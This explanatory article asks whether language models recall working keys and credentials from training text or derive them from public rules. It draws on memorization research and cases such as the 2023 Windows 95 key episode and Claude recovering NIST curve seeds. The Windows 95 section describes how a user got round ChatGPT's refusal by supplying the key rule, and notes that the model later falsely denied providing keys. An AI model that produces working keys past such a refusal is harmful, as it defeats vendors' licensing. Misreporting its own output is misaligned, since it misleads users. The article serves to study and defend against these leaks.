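# When language models produce working keys and credentials from public rules instead of memory

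## What makes a string work as a secret

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes writes a string that works as a secret, such as a product key that activates software or a password that opens an account. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tricked into generating a working key for Windows 95* reports that in 2023 a YouTuber got ChatGPT to produce a set of Windows 95 keys, one of which worked. Nobody can tell at first from looking at such a key whether the model repeated it from its training text or computed it from a published rule.

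Preventing a model from producing working keys requires knowing whether it recalls them from memory or computes them from public rules. Deleting a leaked key from the training text could keep a model from repeating it, but would not stop a model that computes keys. Because the key alone doesn't show how it was produced, it is better to start with the validator, the program or service that decides whether to accept the string. Validators differ greatly in what they check.

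### Well-formed, issued and live

In everyday speech, "valid" can mean three different things. A string is *well-formed* if it fits the published format and passes any public check for that format. A well-formed string is *issued* if the responsible body has assigned it to someone. A string is *live* if the system it belongs to currently accepts it.

The number on a cancelled payment card is well-formed (it fits the card format) and issued (a bank once assigned it to a customer), but it is no longer live, so no shop can charge it. A number that somebody invents to fit the format may be well-formed even though no bank has issued it.

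A string can be live even if nobody issued it. Some old programs accepted every product key that satisfied a certain formula, including keys the maker had never sold, so every well-formed key was live. Most of the trouble with computed keys starts with this kind of check.

Only the validator can settle whether a string is live. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's software code, searches that code for passwords and access tokens that developers have accidentally left in it. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* lists three possible results for a secret, which are active, inactive and unknown. A secret is active if the service that provided it has confirmed this to GitHub, and unknown if GitHub can't check that type of secret or tried and failed. According to GitHub's *Validity checks*, this lets developers deal first with the secrets that an outsider could still exploit. Microsoft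 (2025) offers the same kind of check in its own developer tools and explains "active" as meaning that the credential "still works right now", though the owner may revoke it a minute later. Microsoft also advises developers to treat an unknown result as possibly active, which is sensible because they can't tell whether a string is live by looking at it.

### What a check digit does

Many identification numbers end in a check digit, which is computed from the other digits by a public formula and is meant to catch transcription errors. The Library of Congress' *Calculating the check digit* describes this purpose for the numbers that identify journals and magazines.

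Book numbers make a harmless example, since they are not secrets at all. The International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017) gives the formula for the thirteen-digit International Standard Book Number, or ISBN, in an appendix. Take the number 978-0-306-40615-7. Multiply its first twelve digits alternately by 1 and by 3, and add up the results. With the digits that share a weight grouped together, the sum is:

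1 × (9 + 8 + 3 + 6 + 0 + 1) + 3 × (7 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 6 + 5) = 27 + 66 = 93

The last digit is a check digit, chosen to bring the total up to a multiple of ten. The total here is 93, so the check digit is 7. If the total were already a multiple of ten, the check digit would be 0.

If a bookseller mistypes one digit, the total changes by the size of the error or by three times that size. Neither can be a multiple of ten, so the computer always detects the mistake. It also detects most swaps of two neighbouring digits. But the 6 and the 1 near the end of this number contribute 3×6 + 1 = 19 to the sum, and if they are swapped they contribute 3×1 + 6 = 9. Both end in 9, so the check digit is the same and the wrong number passes. The older ten-digit book numbers caught every such swap because their formula divided by 11 instead of 10, but it needed an eleventh symbol, the letter X, which the bar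 codes used on other goods could not hold.

A check digit doesn't make a number hard to invent. For any twelve digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits satisfies the formula, so a random thirteen-digit string has a one in ten chance of passing. Someone who knows the formula can calculate the last digit and pass every time.

Passing the arithmetic check also does not show that anyone ever assigned the number. A national agency allots a block of numbers to a publisher, which gives one to each edition of a book and reports it to the agency with the title and other details. Once a publisher has assigned a number to a publication, the International ISBN Agency forbids its reuse for another, even if the publisher assigned it by mistake. The digits do not record this history. A number can even pass the check and belong to no possible book, because the agency does not recognise every combination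 of region and publisher codes.

A number can also work despite failing the check, because a public formula constrains only the systems that apply it. Publishers have occasionally printed ISBNs that fail the check, and most libraries and booksellers list the books under those numbers anyway.

Payment card numbers use a similar public check, the Luhn formula, which the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn devised in the 1950s. It doubles every second digit, whereas the book formula triples it, and it also accepts one random string in ten. Many government identity numbers use it. Luhn designed it to catch accidental errors, and a person or program can easily produce a number that passes.

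### Entropy and Kerckhoffs's principle

A string is hard to produce when it is unpredictable, a property technically called entropy. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines entropy as the uncertainty an attacker faces in determining the value of a secret. It is usually measured in bits. A secret with *n* bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one drawn at random from 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, so each additional bit doubles the work of guessing it.

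When the possibilities are not equally likely, the standard formula, which NIST's *Entropy* also gives, weights each one by its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility, and the base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. With N equally likely possibilities, the formula reduces to log₂ N. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so it has about 13.3 bits.

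A string's length is a poor guide to its entropy. Thirteen random digits have about 43 bits of entropy, but a 13-digit ISBN that begins with 978 has at most 30. Its first three digits are fixed, and the last is a check digit that anyone can compute from the others. Only nine digits can vary freely, which gives a billion possibilities.

An average can also mislead. If one user in a hundred picks the same favourite password and everybody else draws one at random from 2⁶⁰ possibilities, the formula gives about 59 bits, yet an attacker who tries the favourite on every account gets into one in a hundred. Some standards therefore use *min-entropy*, which depends only on the most likely value and is less than 7 bits in this example.

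How hard a key is to guess also depends on what the guesser has already seen. A random 128-bit key is practically impossible to guess without having seen it, but its entropy is zero for someone who has read it on a public web page. A language model may have been trained on that page, so it may still be able to produce a key that was generated carefully.

Designers of secure systems have long held that the unpredictability should be in the key. In an 1883 article on military cryptography, August Kerckhoffs required that a cipher system not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern reading that security must lie in the choice of keys alone, and that everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge.

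As Petitcolas points out on his website, the principle only requires the designer to treat the method as public while creating the system, not to publish it. The reasoning is that any secret may get out, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. A new key takes a moment to make, while a new method means changing every device or program that uses the old one.

### Four kinds of string, by what the validator checks

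Whether a published rule is enough to produce a working string depends on what else the validator checks. The strings of concern here fall into four kinds.

| What the validator checks | Example | Is knowing the rule enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A public rule alone | Some product keys of the 1990s | Yes |
| A public rule and a register | Payment card numbers | No, though an invented number may happen to be issued |
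| A random token, looked up in a database | Access tokens for online services | No |
| A digital signature | Signed software licences | No, the private key is also needed |

**A public rule alone.** The program checks this kind of product key on the buyer's own computer, using arithmetic and no list of keys sold. The maker may have hoped to keep the arithmetic secret, but every buyer received a copy of the function that performs it, and people who took such programs apart could work out the rule and write it down. According to Windows Central, the structure of Windows 95 keys had been known for years. Once the rule is public, every string that follows it works as a key, and the maker cannot withdraw the rule without replacing the software on every machine. Kerckhoffs warned against systems like this, whose only secret is their method.

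Some strings are valid only if they follow a formula and also appear in a register. A payment terminal can reject a mistyped card number on the spot, but the bank's records determine whether there is an account to charge. Software makers later did something comparable when they had programs contact an activation server. How many well-formed strings have also been issued depends on how full the register is. For example, publishers in the United States had registered more than 39 million book numbers by 2020, equal to about 4 per cent of the billion well-formed numbers that begin with 978, not counting those registered in other countries. A person who invents book numbers by formula will therefore hit real books fairly often without looking anything up, but the formula won't help them find the number of a particular book.

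**A random token in a database.** Many online services let programs log in with an access token, a long random string that the service generates, stores in some form and later compares with what the program presents. In 2021 GitHub redesigned its tokens so that the last six characters encode a 32-bit checksum that anyone can verify. A random string passes this check about once in 4.3 billion tries, compared with once in ten for the check digit in a book number. The programmer Willison (2021) praised the design because it lets software that scans for leaked tokens distinguish them from chance lookalikes without querying GitHub's database. The checksum shows only that a token is well-formed, so a revoked token still passes, as does one that somebody made up and gave the right last six characters.

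The random part of a token protects it from being guessed. When npm, a GitHub-owned service that distributes JavaScript code, adopted the same format, the entropy of its tokens rose from 128 bits to 178, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format*. At the time of the redesign, GitHub was creating more than 18,000 personal access tokens on its busiest days. Ten years at that rate would produce about 66 million tokens, or roughly 2²⁶. If all of them were still live and had 178 bits of entropy, a random guess would have about a 2⁻¹⁵² chance of matching one, which is effectively zero. Knowing the format, checksum and alphabet would not improve these odds, because the calculation already assumes that the guesser knows them.

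Similarly, a service checks a password by comparing what the user types with a stored record. But people often choose their own passwords, and those are much easier to predict than the output of a random generator.

A **digital signature** scheme uses two mathematically related keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for data such as a customer's name and a licence's expiry date. The validator has only the public key, which it uses to verify that the signature belongs to that data. Under NIST's definition, anyone may know the public key. Every copy of a program can therefore contain both the method and the public key, and someone who knows both still cannot sign a new licence. This makes signed strings quite different from the old product keys, although they may look the same to a customer.

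A valid signature is good evidence that the issuer made the string, provided the private key has stayed private, but it does not prevent copying. NIST says that signatures do not provide confidentiality or protection against replay, the reuse of an intercepted message. A signed licence posted on a public web page will work for anyone who copies it, unless it has expired or the validator also checks a list of withdrawn licences.

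### How a language model writes a string

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a short piece of text, which may be a word, part of a word, or one or a few digits, and is unrelated to the access tokens above. In normal use, the model can no longer look things up in the training text, so anything it retains from that text is in the weights.

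Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The software around it then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Sampling* is the name for picking at random according to the probabilities, and it explains why the same request can produce a different string each time. *Greedy decoding* takes the likeliest token at every step. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability of a whole sequence of T tokens:

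P(Y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Models write numbers in the same way. *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?* (2026) describes models that estimate how many records a database query will return. To answer 16, such a model outputs a 1, receives that 1 back as part of its input, outputs a 6, and then outputs a marker that ends the number. The researchers restricted their models to single-digit tokens because some models' vocabularies lack a token for "16", and the ten digits are enough to write any whole number.

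When nothing in the weights or the request helps predict a string, the formula makes the string's probability depend only on its entropy. If all ten digits are equally likely at each position, every further digit divides the probability of the whole string by ten, so a particular run of nine digits has one chance in a billion. When the training text or the request favours a certain continuation, one token can take nearly all the probability at each step, and the model may produce a long string in full.

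Check digits are especially hard for a program that works this way. To write the final 7 of the book number directly after the other twelve digits, the model would have to do all the multiplying and adding within a single prediction. This is easier if the model first writes out the products, then the running total, then the remainder, because it can use each written result to predict the next. Current models commonly write out such reasoning before they answer.

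A program that only predicts the next token can still follow rules, and in principle there is no limit to how complex the procedure can be. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proved that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could carry out any algorithm if the software around it kept feeding its output back in. The proof used a system of 2,027 simple rules and had the model always choose the most likely token. It shows what is possible, but it doesn't give an error rate for a model doing sums in the middle of a conversation.

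In practice, a model often doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. Many chatbots and agents can use tools, and one of the most common is code execution, in which the model writes a short program, a separate computer runs it, and the result goes back into the text. A few lines of code can apply the book-number formula and give the right check digit every time. The checksum on a GitHub token is only slightly harder to compute, but the code that computes it doesn't produce the random characters in front of it, which have to come from another source.

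## Recalling, deriving and guessing

A model can produce a working string, such as a token, in four ways. *Recall* is producing a string because it was in the training data. *Derivation* is producing it by applying a rule, which the model could do even if the string had never been in the training data. *Guessing* is producing a plausible string from statistical habit, which works only by luck or because the target is predictable. *Copying* is taking the string, or most of it, from the prompt or from a web page that the software had just fetched.

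Copying is easy to mistake for recall. Someone who asks a chatbot for a key often doesn't see the search results behind the answer, and a prompt can contain most of a phone number without anyone noticing. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled for such cues in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, and most of the apparent recall of personal data disappeared. To check for copying, a tester can remove the string from the prompt and the fetched pages and ask again. This can also disrupt genuine recall, since a model may reproduce a memorized passage in one context and not in another (*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, 2026).

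Recall and derivation are harder to separate because the test concerns a training run that never happened. The test is whether the model would still produce the string if every copy had been absent from training and everything else, including the published rule, the prompt and any tools, had stayed the same. A model that follows a rule may choose at random among millions of well-formed strings, so it is unlikely to produce any particular one twice. In that case, the test is whether the string would have been just as likely without the copies. If it would have been much less likely, the model recalled it.

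Finding a string in the training data doesn't settle whether the model recalled it or derived it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model to count from 1 to 1000. The training data may well contain the whole sequence, but a model that can count would write it even if the data didn't.

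A guess also passes this test, since it never depended on a copy. The success rate distinguishes guessing from derivation, because a guessed check digit is right only about one time in ten.

### How much a hit proves

Suppose a club gives its members nine-digit numbers whose last digit is a check digit, calculated from the other eight. There are 100 million well-formed numbers, and the club has issued 20 million of them. A model that uses the formula for the check digit and picks the other digits at random will produce an issued number 20 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if it picks all nine at random.

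Now somebody asks a model for a membership number and gets one that belongs to a real member. This looks like a leak. But a model with perfect recall would produce an issued number every time, and a pure rule-follower would do so one time in five, so the hit is at most five times likelier under recall. Bayes' rule turns this into odds:

odds of recall after the hit = odds before × (1 ÷ 0.2) = odds before × 5

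A person who thought recall and derivation equally likely should now put the odds of recall at 5 to 1 (about 83 per cent). But if the club has never published its list, the person might reasonably have started with odds of 1 to 20. The hit raises those only to 1 to 4, so derivation remains the better explanation. A model that recalls imperfectly would also produce some unissued numbers, which makes the hit weaker evidence for recall.

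If a user asks for a particular member's number, a model that only follows the public rules has one chance in 100 million of producing it, unless the number encodes something the model could know, such as a date of birth. A report that a model produced a "real" number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the number belongs to the person the user asked about or to some other member.

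Next, take an online service that gives each program a random 128-bit token and has issued a million of them. The chance that an invented token matches any of these is

10⁶ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³³

or about 3 in 10³³. Here the starting odds hardly matter. Even someone who had thought recall a one-in-a-billion possibility would have to give up the idea that the model made the token up. The model recalled it or copied it, or there was a flaw in how the service made its tokens.

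If the service's random generator starts from only 32 bits of real unpredictability, it can produce only about 4.3 billion different tokens, however long they look. Anyone who can reproduce the generator would then hit one of the million issued tokens about once in 4,300 tries, which makes the token much easier to guess, more like the membership number.

Repeated attempts widen the gap between the two examples. The table gives the chance of at least one hit for a model that has never seen an issued string and chooses independently each time.

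| Attempts | An issued membership number | An issued 128-bit token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 × 10⁻³³ |
| 10 | 89% | 3 × 10⁻³² |
| 100 | practically certain | 3 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 trillion | practically certain | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

If a user asks for ten membership numbers and publishes only the one that turned out to be real, that is almost no evidence of recall, because a model that only followed the formula would produce at least one real number 89 per cent of the time. The report has to include the failures. The formula alone would give two hits in ten on average, but ten different numbers that all belong to members would be strong evidence of recall, since the formula would produce that result about once in 10 million series. The failures don't need to be counted for the token, because a program that tried a billion tokens a second for a century would have only about one chance in 100 trillion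 of finding a live one, even if none of the million had expired.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write nine random-looking sequences of 10 to 87 characters, each of which appeared in only one of its training documents. Such strings are very unlikely to be guessed, no public rule produces them, and GPT-2 had no web search, so it must have recalled them.

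The membership example depends on issued numbers being scattered evenly across the range. If the club issues them in order from the lowest, they fill the bottom fifth of the range. A model that has learned this practice can produce a real member's number every time without having seen one. The "rule" in a derivation therefore includes anything the issuer does predictably, whether or not the issuer wrote it down.

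### Hard cases

A model may know the check-digit formula only from text it was trained on, perhaps word for word. A number that the model computes from this remembered formula is still derived, because deleting every copy of the number leaves the formula in place. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, say of reasoning in general that the conclusion can be new even though the inference rules and axioms are remembered. Deleting the formula would be much harder than deleting the number, since manuals, textbooks and many programs may contain it, and a capable model might work it out again from a few examples.

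The model may also remember one member's number, change a digit near the end and recompute the check digit. The new number need not have been in the training data, so by the test the model derived it, although it started from a remembered number. Deleting the remembered number from the training data would change which number the model writes but wouldn't stop it from writing one. The altered number has the usual one-in-five chance of belonging to somebody, or a higher chance if the club issues numbers in order, because most numbers close to an issued one will then have been issued too.

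If the model remembers the first eight digits and computes only the ninth, the test classes this mixture as recall. Without the copies, the model would have had no reason to write those eight digits rather than any others, and they hold all of the number's 26.6 bits of entropy. A short prefix that thousands of members share reveals much less. A model that remembers the three digits used by a regional branch, makes up the next five and computes the last has guessed the part that identifies a person.

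Such mixtures are also normal in prose. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied passages that models could continue word for word. They replaced parts of a model's internal representation of the opening words with values from random text and checked whether the next word changed. Only some of the later words depended on the opening in this way. The model produced the others through ordinary prediction, as it would in text it had never seen.

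Some keys appear on so many websites that they are hardly secret any more. A model that writes one has recalled it, since it would not have produced the key if *every* copy had been missing from its training data. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call this recitation when the memorized text has at least six duplicates in that data. Deleting most of the copies may do little to prevent it.

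Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, would describe such a key differently. To test whether a model had tied a passage's ending to its particular beginning, they retrained small models without that exact pairing but left the ending wherever else it occurred. By their measure, a key that a model writes after many different beginnings is common rather than memorized. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and the question about every copy of the key is the relevant one for someone who wants to keep it out of the model's answers.

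The last difficulty is computing time. A public key mathematically determines its private key, so in principle anyone could derive one from the other, but with well-chosen keys the calculation would take far too long. An integrity code, which a browser uses to check that a file has not changed, is a milder example. A list of sample strings in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues includes the integrity code of a small JavaScript file, alongside licence texts and counting sequences. A computer with the file can calculate the code instantly, but a model without tools would have to write out an enormous amount of arithmetic without a mistake.

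A string therefore counts as derived only if the model that produced it could have worked it out with the same tools and amount of computing. So the same code may be recall for a chatbot answering directly and derivation for an agent that can download the file and run a program.

### Two other definitions of memorization

Researchers more often use a definition that doesn't involve hypothetical training runs. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as *extractable with k tokens of context* if some string *p*, exactly *k* tokens long, comes directly before *s* in the training data, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. Its example is a phone number that follows "My phone number is" in the training text and that the model gives as the most likely continuation of those words.

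Testing extractability takes only the model, the training text and a prompt. The counterfactual test can require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large ones. But extractability doesn't show how the model produced the string. If the prompt contains the first eight digits of a member's number, the number counts as extractable when the training data contains the same text, even though the model may have computed the one missing digit. The counting sequence is also extractable. The altered membership number is not, because it was never in the training data. The two tests give the same result for this number, and also for the over-published key.

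The disagreement affects a large share of what researchers have labelled as memorized. Tiwari and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) ÷ P(p)

The ending *s* can be likely after the beginning *p* because the two belong together, which suggests memorization, or because *s* is common everywhere, as "John Doe" is in text about unidentified people. In the largest models of two openly documented families, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorized were statistically common. Even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, the figure was about 40 per cent.

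Huang and colleagues came closer to the counterfactual question of whether a model could write a passage without having trained on it. They studied passages that were rare in the training text of a model with 6.9 billion parameters but that the model reproduced exactly. Of these, 54 per cent followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and another 17 per cent continued an obvious pattern, such as a list of ascending numbers. The rest were variants of other texts or combinations of frequent patterns. Some of the passages were more common in the training text than string searches had shown. The model had not memorized others, because a version saved before it reached them in training could already write them.

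Extractability can also miss secrets that a model has memorized but that nobody has yet got it to write. A model may give a token a much higher probability than chance would, yet greedy decoding may choose something else. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) therefore treats memorization as a property of the model's probabilities, which outputs only help to reveal.

Another approach, from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, measures memorization in bits. Their paper *How much can language models memorize?* (first released in 2025 as *How much do language models memorize?*) divides what a model has learned into *unintended memorization*, which is information about the particular dataset, and *generalization*, which is information about the process that generated the data.

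Without any prior information, a model needs 29.9 bits to specify the nine-digit membership number. The check-digit formula reduces this to 26.6 bits, and it cannot reduce it further if the numbers are scattered at random. If the model gives one member's number a probability of one in a thousand, which corresponds to about 10 bits, the remaining reduction of 16.6 bits must come from copies in the training data or from the prompt. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to strings from a grammar that the researchers knew completely. Full knowledge of the grammar reduces the number of bits by 14.51, so the researchers attribute any further reduction on familiar strings to memorization.

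Counting in bits works well for mixed cases because it can attribute part of a number to memory and part to a formula. If the model remembers the first eight digits of a number, 26.6 bits are attributed to memory and 3.3 to the formula. The over-published key is harder to classify. If the process that generates web text regularly produces that key, then knowing the key is arguably knowledge of the process and counts as generalization.

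Morris and colleagues base their definition of memorization on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, however long that program takes to run. Given the public key, a short program could find the private key by search, though the search would take impractically long. The definition therefore implies that there is almost nothing to memorize, even though a model that writes the private key must in practice have memorized something.

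Morris and colleagues tested how much a model can store by training models on data with no pattern to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorization. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. When trained on ordinary text, their models memorized until they reached this capacity, and then unintended memorization fell as they began to generalize. They trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

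The figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, which it presents as the storage achieved in its tests, not as an upper limit. The club's 20 million issued numbers, at 26.6 bits each, come to 532 million bits. They would fill a model with about 150 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or one with nearly 700 million at 0.8 bits, which is still small by current standards. A register's size alone therefore doesn't rule out recall. However, a real model has to use most of its capacity for other things, and it cannot store a register that was never in its training data.

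### Is there a line between the two?

Recall and derivation may be the ends of a continuum, so the question of which one occurred may not have a clear answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorize a German paragraph. The German speaker could predict many of the words anyway, and so relies less on memory to recite it.

Merullo and colleagues found a gradation between recall and reasoning inside a model. They removed the parts of its weights that contribute little across the data as a whole, which are also the parts that recitation uses most. The edited model could recite only 3 to 16 per cent as much memorized text as before. It kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original performance on tests of logical reasoning, 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without a source to consult, and 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic. In one word problem it wrote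 out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized the sums or needed some specialized machinery to do them. Computing a check digit is also arithmetic, so a model may do it in a way that is closer to remembering than the word "derivation" suggests.

Some evidence supports a sharper division. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained image-recognition networks on maps of which words a model attends to as it writes. The networks could separate memorized passages that the model could largely infer from their openings and those it could not. Dentan and colleagues call the first kind "guessed", a category that would include much of what counts here as derivation or copying.

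For any string, we can ask how the model's probability of producing it would change if copies of the string had been absent from the training data. This counterfactual question has an answer even if the model uses the same weights for remembering and calculating. The change in probability can be large or small, so the question still applies if remembering and calculating differ only by degree. Huang and colleagues ran an approximate version of this experiment. They continued training two copies of a partly trained model on the same data, but inserted new passages into the data for only one. Anything that only this model could recite, it could recite because of the inserted passages.

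The choice of comparison can change which string appears to be memorized first. Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings of different frequency from an artificial language. When they measured how well the model reproduced each string, the most frequent counted as memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. When they instead compared the model with one trained without the string, the order reversed. The most frequent string shared more of its rules with the rest of the data, so a model could learn much of it from other examples, and the string's own copies took longer to make a difference.

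Ordinary prose produces many such intermediate results, because grammar and common phrases make every sentence partly predictable, but secrets produce fewer. A model may write a random 128-bit token with near certainty when its training data contains copies of the token. Without those copies, its chance of producing the token is 1 in 2¹²⁸. For a membership number that the model computed from the formula, the chance is 1 in 100 million both before and after the copies are deleted.

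## Cases in which a public rule was enough

### Windows 95 keys

In 2023 a YouTuber called Enderman asked ChatGPT for a Windows 95 key, and it refused. According to Neowin, ChatGPT's reply was that activation keys are unique to each installation and that users must buy them from the vendor. Windows 95 actually accepts any key that follows a certain rule, though the reply is roughly true of modern software. Enderman then gave ChatGPT the rule, which had been public for years, and had it write 30 strings to fit. He tried them on a fresh copy of Windows 95 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and about one in 30 worked.

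A language model can fill in most of this format by copying the description in the prompt. The difficult part is a divisibility check, which about one in seven random strings passes. A program that followed the format but picked its digits at random would average about four working keys in 30, while one that could also do the arithmetic would produce 30.

ChatGPT got one key right. Random guessing would get no more than one right about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is a little low but compatible with chance. It is not compatible with reliable calculation, since even a model that satisfied the check only half the time would have about one chance in 35 million of doing this badly. Enderman reached the same conclusion, and Tom's Hardware's *YouTuber Tricks ChatGPT Into Generating Windows 95 Keys* quotes his complaint that ChatGPT "doesn't know divisibility".

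ChatGPT therefore guessed the working Windows 95 key by filling in a copied template. Memory is not needed to explain the result, because luck alone would have produced more working keys than Enderman found. The Windows 10 keys that ChatGPT gave out in 2025, by contrast, were already on public websites. None of the three news reports mentions anyone searching the web for the Windows 95 key, so ChatGPT could in principle have remembered it, but there is no reason to think it did.

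The reports disagree about how many strings Enderman tested. Windows Central states that exactly one of the 30 activated Windows. Neowin credits him with "several" valid keys but identifies only one, the second on the list. Tom's Hardware says that he checked "some" of the results and gives the success rate as about one in 30, which is not a true success rate if he tested only some of them. If he had stopped when the second string worked, his success rate would be one in two, but picking at random would produce at least one hit in two tries about 27 per cent of the time. Either result could have occurred without ChatGPT doing any arithmetic.

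A Tom's Hardware reader commented that the YouTuber, Enderman, had really generated the keys and that ChatGPT had done little more than a calculator would. The reader was right about Enderman, who supplied the rule, but the comparison overrates ChatGPT, which got the division wrong where a calculator would not have.

When Enderman thanked ChatGPT for the keys, it denied providing any. He said he had just activated Windows, and it replied that this was "not possible". A model's account of its own output is poor evidence for attribution.

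This failure at division is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which can work through a division in writing or run a short program. They can also do much harder mathematics. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using its model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use.

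### The seeds of the standard elliptic curves

Three months later, a Claude model found a rule that nobody had given it. The problem concerned elliptic curves, which underlie many of the digital signatures that protect websites and software. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of standard curves, the best known of which have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where "mod p" means that only remainders after division by the prime number p count. Everyone who uses a particular curve shares its p, its b and a fixed starting point called the base point. Each user picks a secret number, multiplies the base point by it according to a special rule, and publishes the result. The security depends on how hard it is to work back from the result to the secret number.

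In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) explains that this should be hard for nearly every value of b, but that somebody could in principle engineer a value that makes it easy. To prevent this, the standard computes b from a published 160-bit number, the *seed*, using a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the output. But a designer who knew of a class of weak curves could still try seeds until one produced a weak curve.

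The seeds came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain how it had chosen them. Cryptographers had some reason to worry because the NSA had put a backdoor in a different standard, a hidden weakness that its maker can exploit. In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA how the seeds had been made. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English message but could not remember the message or the exact procedure. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him recalling that the message was something like a request for a pay rise for himself and a colleague.

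Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, or triple that if the winner donated it to a nonprofit. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the winners donated the money. People hunting for the seeds, including some Anthropic employees, had focused on finding the lost joke.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee did not mention the joke. Antipov (2026) reports in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* that the model needed less than half an hour.

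Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarizes Anthropic's account of the search. Claude started from the hypothesis that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and wrote code to look for traces of such generators in the seeds. When it divided the seeds into 32-bit pieces, it found some seeds in which every piece began with a zero bit. Anthropic put the chance of this happening by accident at 1 in 5,810. A common generator called lrand48 would explain the zeros, because its outputs are only 31 bits long.

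That generator keeps a 48-bit number as its internal state and updates it by a fixed formula:

Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + c) mod 2⁴⁸

Here a and c are published constants. The seeds of the five main curves reveal less about the state, because the NSA's program kept only one byte of each output. But each seed has 20 bytes, or 160 bits, which is more than enough to determine a 48-bit state. Claude recovered the states with lattice reduction, a standard algebraic technique for this kind of problem.

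The formula also works in reverse, so Claude could run the generator backwards until it reached a possible starting state. Each starting state contained a clock time in seconds since 1970. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the time was in the early hours of 16 August 1997 (UTC). The program had drawn 20 bytes at a time and tested whether they gave a usable curve, and the published P-256 seed was its 1,842nd candidate.

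In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own version of the program. Ten published seeds, five from the NIST standard and five from a related one, trace back to six starting times between May 1997 and April 1998.

The chance of matching a given 160-bit seed by luck is about 2⁻¹¹⁵, even allowing for all 2³² possible starting times and the first 10,000 candidates from each. The match therefore shows that the answer is right, but not whether the model derived it or recalled it. The evidence for derivation is that no known text contained the answer. Solinas had forgotten the procedure, the NSA had published nothing about it, and people had searched for it for years. A model that relied on what its training text said about the seeds would have repeated the incorrect story of the joke.

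Claude presumably learned about the generator and lattice reduction from its training text, but the answer still counts as derived, like a membership number computed from a remembered check-digit formula.

Cook is less impressed. He notes that the search took a lot of brute force, and he regards even choosing what to try as a sort of higher-level brute force. Algebra plays a larger part in Owen's summary. The disagreement matters for judging how clever the model was, but trying many possibilities by computer is still derivation.

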